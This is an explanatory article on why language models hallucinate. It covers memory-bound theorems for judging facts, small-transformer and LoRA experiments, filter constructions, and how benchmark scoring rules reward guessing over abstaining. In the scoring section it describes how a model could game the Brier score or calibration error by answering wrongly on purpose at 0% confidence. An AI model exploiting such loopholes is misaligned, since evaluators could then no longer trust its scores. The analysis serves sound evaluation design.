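- A share q* = b / (−ln(1 − x*)) of the non-facts gets the same score x*.
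- All other non-facts get a score of 0.

The learner needs log₂(1/q*) bits per fact. For example, if a = 0.105 and b = 0.072, every fact and about 3.1% of non-facts score 0.9, and the learner needs 5 bits per fact.

The proof puts a price on each kind of loss, c for facts and d for non-facts, and looks for the P and Q that minimise

KL(P‖Q) + c · (average of −ln x over P) + d · (average of −ln(1 − x) over Q)

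using natural logarithms throughout. For any given Q, the best P takes the scores in Q and reweights each in proportion to xᶜ. A score of 0 gets no weight, so no fact ever scores 0. That makes sense because the penalty would be infinite.

With this P filled in, only Q is left to choose. Moving a small share of non-facts to the score x changes the total in proportion to

g(x) = −xᶜ/C − d · ln(1 − x)

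where C is the average of xᶜ over Q. The best Q uses only scores at which g is lowest. Guo and Li show that g starts at 0 when x = 0, rises, falls to a single dip and then climbs to infinity as x approaches 1. The non-facts can therefore sit only at 0 or at the bottom of the dip, which is x*. If they all sat at 0, the facts would have scores that no non-fact ever gets, and the memory cost would be infinite. If they all sat at x*, the learner couldn't tell facts from non-facts at all and would break the limits. So the non-facts split between the two scores, while the reweighting puts every fact at x*. P then has all its weight at a score where Q has a share q*, which makes the divergence log₂(1/q*).

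Informally, giving a non-fact a score above 0 saves memory only if some facts get the same score. Otherwise it increases the loss without saving memory, so a score of 0 is at least as good. The model therefore never gains by giving only non-facts a middling score, its closest equivalent to "I don't know".

### Five bits and ten bits

Suppose everyone in a large population has a random seven-digit library card number. Storing a number exactly takes 23.3 bits, and for each person almost 10 million numbers are wrong. The table shows the formula's results for smaller memory budgets. The shared score x* minimises the total loss when facts and non-facts count equally, and it equals 1/(1 + q*).

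| Bits per fact | Share of non-facts accepted (q*) | Shared score (x*) | Wrong numbers accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.80 | 2,500,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 312,500 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.999 | 9,766 |

Each extra bit of memory halves the number of false claims the learner accepts but raises the score of those it still accepts, so the remaining errors are more confident. At 10 bits, the learner accepts nearly 10,000 wrong numbers for each person, but a tester who tried 1,000 random wrong numbers would expect to find about one that it accepts.

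Forgetting is a poor alternative under this loss. A learner with the same 5 bits per fact that keeps only half of its facts can cut the share of non-facts it accepts from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 4,096. But it can't tell the forgotten facts from the rejected non-facts, so the best score it can give them all is about one third. Its average loss is 0.48, against 0.07 for the learner that accepts every fact and 1 in 32 non-facts. A learner with no memory, which scores everything at one half, has a loss of 0.69.

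### Why a threshold can't remove these errors

Raising the threshold cuts false acceptances without losing many facts if those false claims tend to score lower than the facts. At the optimum, log-loss doesn't give them lower scores, even though it penalises confident errors heavily. For example, with 1,000 facts, a million non-facts and 5 bits per fact, all the facts score 0.97, and so do 31,250 non-facts. Any threshold up to 0.97 accepts all 32,250 claims, and any higher threshold rejects them all.

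A randomised rule could reject half of the claims that score 0.97, but it would lose half of the facts too. The same goes for any procedure that sees only the score, however elaborate, because the score is identical for the two groups. Nor does it help to change how training balances the two kinds of loss while the budget stays fixed. That moves x* up or down but leaves q* alone, since q* depends only on the number of bits. (A yes-or-no judge with separate limits on its two error rates obeys the same theorem, though its errors can take a different form.)

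### Small transformers and random strings

Guo and Li tested the prediction using 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as facts. They trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters from scratch to score these strings high and all others low. Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of fresh random strings as non-facts, and training ran for 30,000 passes. They also varied the fact weight, which sets how much loss on facts counts relative to loss on non-facts, from 0.25 to 8. They then scored all the facts and 200,000 new non-facts.

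In every setting, some non-facts scored as high as facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were tightly bunched, and the peaks were close to the x* and q* that the formula gives for the models' losses. To measure how efficiently the models used their memory, Guo and Li sorted the scores into 50 bins and computed the divergence between facts and non-facts. This divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The total was nearly 2 bits per parameter, consistent with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for invented biographies.

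The match is only approximate. With a low fact weight, the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out instead of gathering at one or two points. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's design and to the function that maps its output to between 0 and 1. When scores spread out, a threshold can help because it may cut off more non-facts than facts. An overhead of 12% also doesn't guarantee the predicted shape, because the companion theorem applies only in the limit as the overhead goes to zero.

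They ran a further check with the mid-sized design, shrinking the pool of plausible strings so that facts made up a larger share of it:

| Share of claims that are facts | Fact weight | Measured bits per fact | Minimum bits per fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| 0.3% | 4 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 3% | 1 | 1.95 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 3% | 4 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.86 | 2.75 | 1.40 |
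| 30% | 4 | 2.95 | 2.04 | 1.45 |

Guo and Li state that facts made up 0.3% of claims in the main experiment too. This can't be right if the non-facts came from all possible 15-letter strings, because the 15,145 facts would then be only about one part in 10¹⁷. The error matters little, because the overhead hardly changes until facts are common.

By the formula, a model with 1.61 bits per fact accepts about a third of all random strings and gives them a score of around 0.75. This is a confident error in the sense that facts get the same score, but it is much less extreme than a language model being almost sure of a rare falsehood. At 2 bits per parameter, even the largest of the three models would have held only about 4.4 bits per string, so the predictions for 5 and 10 bits are extrapolations.

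### Fine-tuning Qwen on ID numbers and ISBNs

The other experiment started from Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model with about 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li used LoRA to train 104,448 added weights at rank 2 or 208,896 at rank 4. One version of the task used 10,000 random 13-digit ID numbers as facts. The other used 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. To make a false ISBN, they kept the first four digits of a real one, randomised the next eight, recalculated the final check digit and discarded the result if it was among the 10,000 facts.

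The twelve runs used different ranks, data and fact weights. In all of them, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum for the losses reached. Facts clustered near one high score, as did a visible share of non-facts, though the scores fit the predicted shape less closely than those of the models trained from scratch. Pretraining made learning much faster but did not bring the models measurably closer to the theoretical limit.

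The fine-tuned models stored far less per trainable weight than the small transformers, about 0.17 bits at rank 4 and 0.27 bits at rank 2, or roughly 3.6 and 2.8 bits per fact. After allowing for the overhead, the formula gives a false-acceptance rate of about one in eight at rank 4 and one in five at rank 2. The model thus accepted a large share of made-up numbers despite having 2 billion parameters, because only the small added part could learn the new facts.

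The ISBN data are a weaker test of real-world facts than they appear. The first four digits identify at most a broad language or country group, and the publisher's code comes later, among the digits that Guo and Li randomised. Real ISBNs, unlike the false ones, cluster in the number blocks of actual publishers. A model that had learned which blocks were in use could therefore reject some false ISBNs without storing any particular book. The overhead figure wouldn't show this shortcut, because it compares the model's scores only with the best possible scores at the same losses.

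Both experiments trained models directly on the theorem's loss, with labelled non-facts. They show that ordinary training can come close to the optimum when the task exactly matches the theory. They are weaker evidence about a commercial chatbot, which isn't trained on anything like millions of random false birthdays labelled "false".

### Random facts, rare truth and a closed world

The memory requirement in Guo and Li's theorem applies in full only to facts with no pattern. If a claim's wording hints at whether it is true, a model can reject some non-facts without using memory to store individual facts. Xu and colleagues use a different method to derive the same limit for purely random facts. If a model accepts every fact and its scores carry R bits per fact, its false-acceptance rate is at least 2^−R. Guo is an author of both papers, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

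Real models don't treat all claims alike, either. A date one day off the true one, or a claim about someone with a similar name, may be much easier to mistake for a fact than a random claim. Guo and Li point out that their lower bound still holds. But it applies to the average rate of acceptance over all non-facts, and a model that accepts 3% of them on average could accept close imitations far more often.

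The premise that truth is rare is easier to check, because Guo and Li calculate the first correction for facts that aren't vanishingly rare. For birthdays, where one claim in 365 is true, the correction lowers the memory needed for a 1-in-32 false-acceptance rate by only 0.06 bits per fact. The formula fails for birthdays at 10 bits, because about 9.95 bits are enough to record exactly which claims are true, and 8.5 are enough for a learner that knows each person has just one birthday. The theorem doesn't help with questions such as whether someone is left-handed or right-handed, where half of the plausible claims may be true.

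Assuming a closed world, in which every claim outside the training facts counts as false, makes the model's task easier, although it seems the least realistic premise. Kalai and co-authors trace many errors to facts that a model never saw. Guo and Li remove this source of error by letting the model see every fact and telling it to reject everything else, but the model still makes confident errors. In an open world, the model would have to deal with both unseen facts and limited memory.

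### Log-loss and imperfect training

The claim in Guo and Li's abstract that the optimal strategy is "not to abstain or forget" depends more on log-loss than on the premises about facts, and it doesn't follow from limited memory alone. Log-loss rules out forgetting because its penalty for giving a true claim a score of 0 is infinite. Under another penalty for facts, the step of the proof that reweights Q gives each score a weight of e^(−c × penalty). If the penalty has an upper limit, as squared error does, this weight never reaches zero, so every score that non-facts get, including the lowest, also goes to some facts. With any such loss, the best use of memory includes some forgetting, unless the limits allow no error on facts at all.

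Guo and Li defend the choice of log-loss on the grounds that it is the standard way to train and test probability estimates and matches the pretraining objective. That is a fair defence of log-loss as a measure of confidence, but the size of the shared score depends on the mix of true and false claims that the loss averages over. At 5 bits, the score is 0.97 for an even mix and 0.08 if one claim in 365 is true. In both cases, facts and accepted non-facts receive the same score.

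No real model uses its memory perfectly. A less efficient learner has higher losses than the theory gives for its memory budget, and its errors could also take a different form, such as scores that decline gradually. The experiments suggest that this inefficiency matters little for small models on the right task, but they don't show whether it matters for large ones.

Training also determines how much information a model stores. In the table of random strings, raising the fact weight from 1 to 4 made the models more prone to accept false claims and cut the information they stored from 1.81 to 1.58 bits per fact. Guo and Li conclude that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts. They add that weight decay, dropout, early stopping and other common techniques that help a model generalise by discouraging it from memorising noise may also discourage it from memorising random facts, such as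 a stranger's birthday, which look much like noise to a small model.

### Writing an answer instead of judging a claim

The result for judging claims doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, which mostly write answers. A model judging claims can give twelve different birthdays for the same person a score of 0.97 each, but a model writing an answer spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible dates, so at most one date can have more than half.

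Suppose that a model has an average of 5 bits of memory per birthday and is scored by log-loss on the true date. With no memory, its average loss is 8.5 bits. Each stored bit can lower the loss by at most one, so the lowest it can reach is 3.5. The model can reach 3.5 by narrowing every birthday down to about 11 dates and giving each a probability of 9%. It does equally well by storing 59% of the birthdays exactly and spreading its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. (A fixed rule based on people's names could decide whose birthdays to store, so the choice itself needs no memory.) In the second case, the model forgets 41% of the birthdays, and the probabilities it gives for them accurately reflect its uncertainty. Log-loss on written answers therefore does not favor confident error over forgetting.

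In both cases, the model does not give a wrong date the near-certain probability it would give a well-known date. If someone asked the question several times, the answers would vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Kalai's birthday.

Guo and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues that used 400,000 synthetic written profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in its training data, and a model with 7.2 million parameters made up nearly everything about them. Both wrote fluent profiles with false details instead of leaving gaps. Guo and Li treat this as the kind of error their theory predicts. But a model trained only on complete profiles has no examples of gaps to imitate, so the false details don't show that it would still make them up if abstaining were an option.

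The theory of judging applies again when a model is allowed to abstain. To decide whether to answer, the model has to judge whether it knows this person's birthday, which means testing whether the person belongs to the set of people it knows. In the example by Wang and colleagues, an exact record of which 48 questions out of 5,000 a learner can answer takes 387 bits. A record that works like a Bloom filter would take about 240, at 5 bits for each of the 48. It would recognise all 48 questions but also lead the learner to answer about 155 of the others, on which it could only guess. A model that saves memory by keeping an inexact record of what it knows will sometimes answer when it should decline. Neither theory settles whether it will then sound sure of itself.

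### Information that the score leaves out

A threshold on the final score cannot separate a false claim from a true one with the same score. A developer can also use other evidence, including the network's internal activity as it processes a claim and how its answers vary over repeated attempts. Two claims that both score 0.97 could differ in these respects, and a detector that used them might separate the true claim from the false one.

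The weights limit what such a detector could achieve. Xu and colleagues state that the scores can't carry more information about the facts than the weights do, and the weights can't hold more than their total storage. The same limit applies to anything a detector computes from the claim and the weights. If the weights hold 8 bits per fact but the final score conveys only 5, better use of internal signals could cut false acceptances at full recall from 1 in 32 to as few as 1 in 256. If the score already conveys everything the weights hold about the facts, internal signals add nothing. Search isn't subject to this limit because it brings in information from outside the weights.

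We don't yet know how much more information a model's weights hold than its scores in practice. The divergence that Guo and Li measured is the information in the scores, so their overheads of 12% to 22% don't show how much more the weights may have held. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models often fail to produce facts they demonstrably hold, which is some reason to expect a gap in deployed models. But their study looked at written answers to questions and didn't test whether those facts could help a model reject false claims.

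## Which limits on forgetting and false claims can be met together

Suppose a library wants a model to check claims about which card number belongs to which person. It might require the model to accept at least 90% of the true claims and at most 1% of the false ones. Whether a model can meet both limits depends on its memory budget. When facts are rare among plausible claims, a theorem by Guo and Li gives the fewest bits per fact that allow a recall of r and a false-acceptance rate of f:

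KL(r‖f) = r · log₂(r/f) + (1 − r) · log₂[(1 − r)/(1 − f)]

This formula is the KL divergence for a judge with only two scores, which accepts facts with probability r and non-facts with probability f. Meeting the library's limits takes 5.5 bits of memory per fact. With 100% recall, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to log₂(1/f), which is 6.64 bits for a false-acceptance rate of 1%. If r is no higher than f, a model needs no memory because it can meet both limits by accepting claims at random.

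Xu and colleagues turn the same trade-off into a direct bound on false acceptance. If a model's scores carry R nats of information per fact (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats), then

f ≥ exp(−(R + h(r))/r), where h(r) = −r · ln r − (1 − r) · ln(1 − r)

Turning scores into verdicts can't add information about the facts, so the divergence between the verdicts on facts and on non-facts is at most R. The bound follows from writing out this divergence, dropping the nonnegative term −(1 − r) · ln(1 − f), and solving for f. Dropping the term makes little difference when f is small, but it weakens the bound when the memory budget is close to zero. For example, a model with no memory and 50% recall must accept 50% of non-facts, but the simplified bound gives a minimum of only 25%.

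The h(r) in the bound comes from the freedom to choose which facts to lose. Suppose we search the earlier list of random rules, each of which accepts an arbitrary share f of all claims, for one that accepts at least 500 of 1,000 facts. Any 500 will do, and there are nearly 2^1000 ways to pick them. A suitable rule therefore appears much earlier in the list than one that must accept 500 particular facts, and recording its position takes almost 1,000 fewer bits.

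### One budget, several operating points

With 6.64 bits (4.605 nats) per fact, a model can operate at any of the points below. The last two columns apply these points to the earlier example of seven-digit card numbers, where each person has almost 10 million possible wrong numbers.

| Recall | Lowest false-acceptance rate | Wrong numbers accepted per person | The same, if a full-recall model rejects claims at random |
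|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.90% | 90,200 | 99,000 |
| 90% | 0.42% | 41,800 | 90,000 |
| 75% | 0.10% | 10,200 | 75,000 |
| 50% | 0.0025% | 250 | 50,000 |

Forgetting a tenth of the facts cuts false acceptances by more than half, and forgetting half of the facts cuts them by a factor of 400. The freed memory allows stricter checks on the remaining facts.

Guo and Li describe a filter that can reach these rates. It uses a prime number q close to 1/f and a hash function that turns each claim into a list of random-looking numbers from 0 to q − 1. The filter stores one list of the same length, with at least one nonzero entry. To check a claim, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and accepts the claim if q divides the total. A non-fact passes with probability 1/q. The builder searches for a stored list that lets the required share of facts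 pass, and any of the facts can make up that share.

For 1,000 facts at full recall and a false-acceptance rate of about 1%, the stored list needs about 1,000 entries of 6.64 bits each. At 50% recall, q is about 40,000, so each entry takes 15.3 bits, but the list needs only about 435 entries. The filter's size doesn't depend on how many non-facts there are. Guo and Li note that the construction isn't efficient in practice. The construction proves that these operating points are possible, but not that ordinary training would reach them.

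### Planned forgetting and later rejection

The last column of the table describes a model at the log-loss optimum, where every fact and 1% of non-facts share one score. If a developer then finds 1% too high, rejecting half of the accepted claims at random lowers recall to 50% and false acceptance to 0.5%, but doesn't change the share of accepted claims that are true. That false acceptance rate is 200 times what the same memory would have allowed if the model had been built for 50% recall.

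Achieving 50% recall with 0.5% false acceptance takes only 2.8 bits per fact by the formula, so more than half of the model's memory is wasted. Guo and Li write that thresholding only moves a model "along the frontier" of possible operating points, but random rejection can leave it far short of that frontier. This comparison is calculated from their theorems and the bound by Xu and colleagues, not measured in an experiment. Real models would probably fall between the two columns, because a threshold can do better than random rejection when scores are spread out, as some were in Guo and Li's experiments.

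Planned forgetting has to happen during training, and reweighting facts under log-loss isn't enough because the optimum still keeps every fact. A developer could use a loss that limits the penalty for missing a fact, or leave some facts out of the training data. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ye, Feldman and Talwar, which found that pruning training data can help models use limited memory for facts more effectively.

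A developer who chooses which facts the model keeps loses some of this benefit. Suppose the library wants the model to keep the numbers of its most active members, who make up half of the membership. The model can then use 13.3 bits for each of those facts, which allows a false-acceptance rate of 0.01%. That is four times the rate in the table, where the model could keep any half of the facts, but still 50 times lower than the rate with random rejection.

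### Why a limit of zero is different

With f = 0, the first term of the formula becomes r · log₂(r/0), which is infinite for any recall above zero. Guo and Li conclude that when the number of plausible claims is unlimited, a model can avoid all false acceptances only by rejecting everything or by having unlimited memory for each fact. They add that this rules out a "reverse Bloom filter", which would miss some members of a set but never accept an outsider. Such a filter would have to identify exactly every member it accepts, which takes more memory as the number of possible outsiders grows.

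For a closed list of claims, a model with finite memory can avoid accepting any false ones. Storing a person's seven-digit card number exactly takes 23.3 bits, and the model can then reject every other number for that person. With only 6.64 bits per person, it could use a fixed rule to pick 28.6% of the members, store their numbers exactly, and accept no false claims by rejecting all other numbers.

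The memory required rises once people can ask about non-members. Suppose the library has 10,000 members, with names drawn at random from 160 million possible names. An exact list of the members' names takes another 15.4 bits per member, for a total of 38.7. Each tenfold increase in the number of possible names adds 3.3 bits per member, so the memory required grows slowly. Guo and Li call identifying every non-fact "infinitely expensive", which describes the limit where the supply of possible claims is endless. But nobody can list every false claim that a user of a general chatbot might type, so its developer has no finite memory budget at which to stop.

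Such a model therefore can't meet a customer's demand for "no hallucinations" from its weights alone unless it declines everything. The customer could instead specify a maximum error rate, the kinds of claims that rate applies to and the lowest acceptable recall, or could restrict the model to a closed list of claims or let it look facts up. Testing can't establish a false-acceptance rate of zero either, because a model that rejects all of 1,000 randomly chosen non-facts could still have a rate of about 0.3%.

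### The memory needed to abstain

A model that answers questions has to store the answers, and it also has to recognise which questions it can answer. Suppose it has learned one random fact about each of n people, such as a birthday, and each fact has K equally likely values. It must answer correctly about those people and may name a date for at most a share e of everyone else. If the known people are a tiny, random part of all the people someone might ask about, the memory it needs per fact is at least

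log₂ K + log₂(1/e)

This follows from the bound for judging claims, because the model can be used as a judge that accepts a claimed birthday only if it matches the model's own answer. The judge accepts every birthday the model has learned. For a stranger, the model gives a date with probability at most e, and this date matches a randomly chosen one with probability 1/K. The judge's false-acceptance rate is thus at most about e/K, so at full recall the model needs log₂(K/e) bits per fact, which is the sum above.

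For birthdays and e = 1%, the two parts are 8.5 and 6.6 bits, 15.2 in total. A model with only 8.5 bits per birthday can answer every question about the people whose birthdays it has stored, but it has no bits left to distinguish them from strangers. If it must also decline 99% of questions about strangers, the frontier formula gives a maximum recall of about 62%.

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in data structures. In *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008) consider a program that must tell whether each name in a collection is a girl's or a boy's. It may give any answer for a string outside the collection. They show that slightly more than one bit per name is enough, because the program doesn't have to store the names. It would answer "girl" or "boy" even for "table", and give the same answer every time.

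Their structure is an array of short bit strings. A hash function assigns each name to several positions in the array, and the answer is the XOR of the entries at those positions, which has a 1 wherever an odd number of the entries have a 1. The program fills the array by solving a system of equations, one for each name. With three positions per name, the array needs about 1.12 entries per name, and with six it needs about 1.004. Storing r-bit answers can therefore take barely more than r bits per name. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) describes a later design that also avoids storing the names and has less overhead than the simpler version it builds on.

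Such a structure can abstain if each entry is lengthened by log₂(1/e) bits to make room for a short fingerprint calculated from the name. Given a name, the program recovers an answer and a fingerprint, and it gives the answer only if the fingerprint matches the name. For an unknown name, the fingerprint matches by chance with probability e. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh report that Chazelle and colleagues used entries of this length, r + log₂(1/e) bits, in a structure called a Bloomier filter. With close to one entry per name, the memory needed is close to the lower bound derived above.

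A language model may need fewer bits for recognition than this suggests. If it knows half of the people anyone will ask about, recording exactly which ones it knows takes only two bits per known person. Several facts about a person can also share the same recognition bits. The invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had 47.6 bits of details each, so recognising a person at e = 1% would add only 14% to that. But sharing works only if the model knows either all of those details or none. GPT-4o, for instance, recognised the Chinese hacking contest but didn't know the names of its challenges.

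### Setting the limits by harm

How much forgetting is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the library's model misses a true card number, a clerk spends a minute looking it up. If it accepts a false one, someone may borrow books on a stranger's card, which might take 100 minutes to sort out. Let λ be the harm of accepting a non-fact divided by the harm of missing a fact, multiplied by the number of non-facts the model has to judge for each fact. The expected harm per fact judged, measured in missed facts, is then

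(1 − r) + λ · f

The table gives this harm for a model with 6.64 bits per fact that plans its forgetting as well as the theory allows.

| Recall | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9.03 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 4.28 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the library's model judges equal numbers of true and false claims, λ is 100, and the best recall is about 74%. The harm is then roughly a third of what it would be if the model kept every fact or rejected every claim. At λ = 100, randomly rejecting claims after training wouldn't help, because the harm stays at 1.00 whatever share the model rejects. The best recall is above 99% for λ = 10 and about 54% for λ = 1,000.

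The best limits also depend on the model's memory. With 10 bits per fact instead of 6.64, the best recall at λ = 100 rises from 74% to about 99%. To set sensible limits, a developer needs to estimate how much the model can store as well as how harmful forgetting and false claims are.

Sometimes a law or a contract sets a maximum error rate. If the library may accept at most one in 10,000 false claims, a model with 6.64 bits per fact can reach at most 57% recall. If the library also requires 90% recall, the model needs 11.5 bits per fact.

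These calculations treat all facts as equally valuable and all non-facts as equally harmful. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong birthday, so a developer may want different limits for different subjects. The developer may also want a separate limit for non-facts that closely resemble facts, because an average rate can hide them and readers are least likely to check them.

### Per claim, per question and per long answer

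A 1% error rate is much stricter when counted per question than per date. Suppose a model judges each possible birthday separately, accepts 1% of false dates and answers a question whenever it accepts at least one date. For a stranger, it accepts 3.65 of the 365 dates on average. If its errors are independent, it gives an answer for 97% of strangers. To answer only 1% of questions about strangers, it must accept no more than about one false date in 36,500. At full recall, this takes log₂ 36,500 ≈ 15.2 bits per birthday, the same total as before.

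Someone who reads a biography written by a model sees only the claims that the model chose to include. As in the earlier test with 1,000 birthdays, the share of these that are true depends on the mix of claims the model judged. Xu and colleagues write it as

ρ · r / [ρ · r + (1 − ρ) · f]

where ρ is the share of true claims among all those the model judges. Take a model that drafts possible statements, judges each one and keeps the first 20 that it accepts. Its recall is 100% and its false-acceptance rate is 1%. If half of its drafts are true, about 1% of the statements it keeps are false, and 18% of its biographies contain at least one error. If only a tenth of its drafts are true, as might happen with an obscure subject, 8% of the statements are false and 82% of the biographies contain an error.

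Calibrated confidence can limit errors among the claims a reader sees. Xu and colleagues show that if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it accepts only claims with a confidence of at least 0.95, then at least 95% of the claims it accepts are true. This holds for any ρ, as long as the model is calibrated on that mix of claims. However, the model may still accept few true claims, and a 20-statement biography could still contain one false statement on average.

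The percentages for whole biographies assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong. If errors cluster in this way, the same share of false statements leaves more biographies free of errors but puts more errors in the rest.

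## How scoring rules reward or punish abstention

On a test that counts only correct answers, a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. If its best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. A model that guesses 3,650 strangers' birthdays at random will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and will score about 10 points more than if it had abstained on all of them.

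Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the question. As long as one of a finite number of possible answers is right, at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer beats abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on where the model's beliefs come from, so a model with a search engine has the same reason to guess whenever its search doesn't settle a question.

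Scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and which version to release. Developers can also use scores as rewards in training, which directly teaches a model to guess or abstain.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) · L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. A tester who wants answering to pay only above a chosen t can solve for the penalty:

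L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The table shows the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
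| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A tester can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues trace penalties of this kind to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and note that India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. Exam penalties can be mild. With five options per question, a quarter-point penalty makes a blind guess worth zero on average, but a student who can rule out one option should still guess.

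The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. The library in the earlier example, where a false card number does 100 times the harm of a missed one, would also need a threshold of 99%.

### Net score, F-scores and proper scoring rules

The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

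Another common measure, the F-score, combines two rates: the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either rate is low. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F = 2C/(N + A)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. It therefore raises the score only if p is greater than F/2, half the model's current score. A model with an F-score of 0.4 gains by answering any question on which it is more than 20% sure, and a model with a lower score gains by answering at even lower confidence. The threshold can never exceed 50%, however harmful errors may be.

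The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them how wrong answers would count. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's figures for these models, given earlier, come from a different run. The table shows the scores calculated from these rates, in percentage points.

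| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Correct among attempted | 43.5 | 21.1 | undefined |
| F-score | 23.4 | 20.9 | 0 |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

Accuracy is the only one of these measures on which o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini has a much better net score, but a program that always prints "I don't know" would score higher than both models. A model can reach 100% on the share correct among attempted questions by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

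All of these measures treat a hesitant wrong answer like a confident one. A tester who wants to tell them apart can ask the model for its confidence and apply a *proper scoring rule*, under which a model gets the best average score by stating its true confidence. Log-loss is one such rule. Another is the Brier score, which charges (x − y)² for a stated confidence of x, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average charge is

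(x − p)² + p · (1 − p)

which is smallest when x equals p. A wrong answer costs 0.30 at 55% confidence and 0.98 at 99%.

Used alone, the Brier score can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. A model that gives a wrong answer on purpose and states 0% confidence receives no penalty, while one that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and states that confidence, receives an average penalty of 0.24. Kalai and colleagues make a similar objection to calibration error, which is reported alongside accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. A model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

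Asking the same questions at many thresholds closes this loophole. Suppose that abstaining earns t points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The tester tries every t from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence x is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, its score is

[1 + y − (x − y)²]/2

This is a Brier score with added credit for being right. An honest model gets (1 + p²)/2 on average, so it gains both by finding the most likely answer and by correctly judging its chance of being right. A tester can therefore get much of the benefit of a proper scoring rule from a few stated thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioural calibration* for the ability to answer and abstain correctly at every threshold.

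### Errors that more memory would not prevent

Kalai and colleagues' theory, first published as a preprint in September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026, also explains why models have so many questions to guess at. Their earlier bound, which ties a model's rate of generating errors to its error rate as a judge of validity, is in full

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text.

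The factor of two arises because the judge is tested on an even mixture of valid and false statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the judge accepts one only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. If the judge wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, those statements make up 5% of the mixture. A calibrated model gives about 10% of its probability to rejected statements. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that 10% goes to false statements.

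For random facts, the number of unavoidable errors depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A large share of facts that appear once suggests that many others don't appear at all. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of past observations that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new.

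The supplement to the article proves the link to errors. A model's output can't depend on an answer missing from its training data, so we can treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The judge will then be wrong half the time on average, whichever answers it accepts. Doubling this gives an error rate equal to the unseen share.

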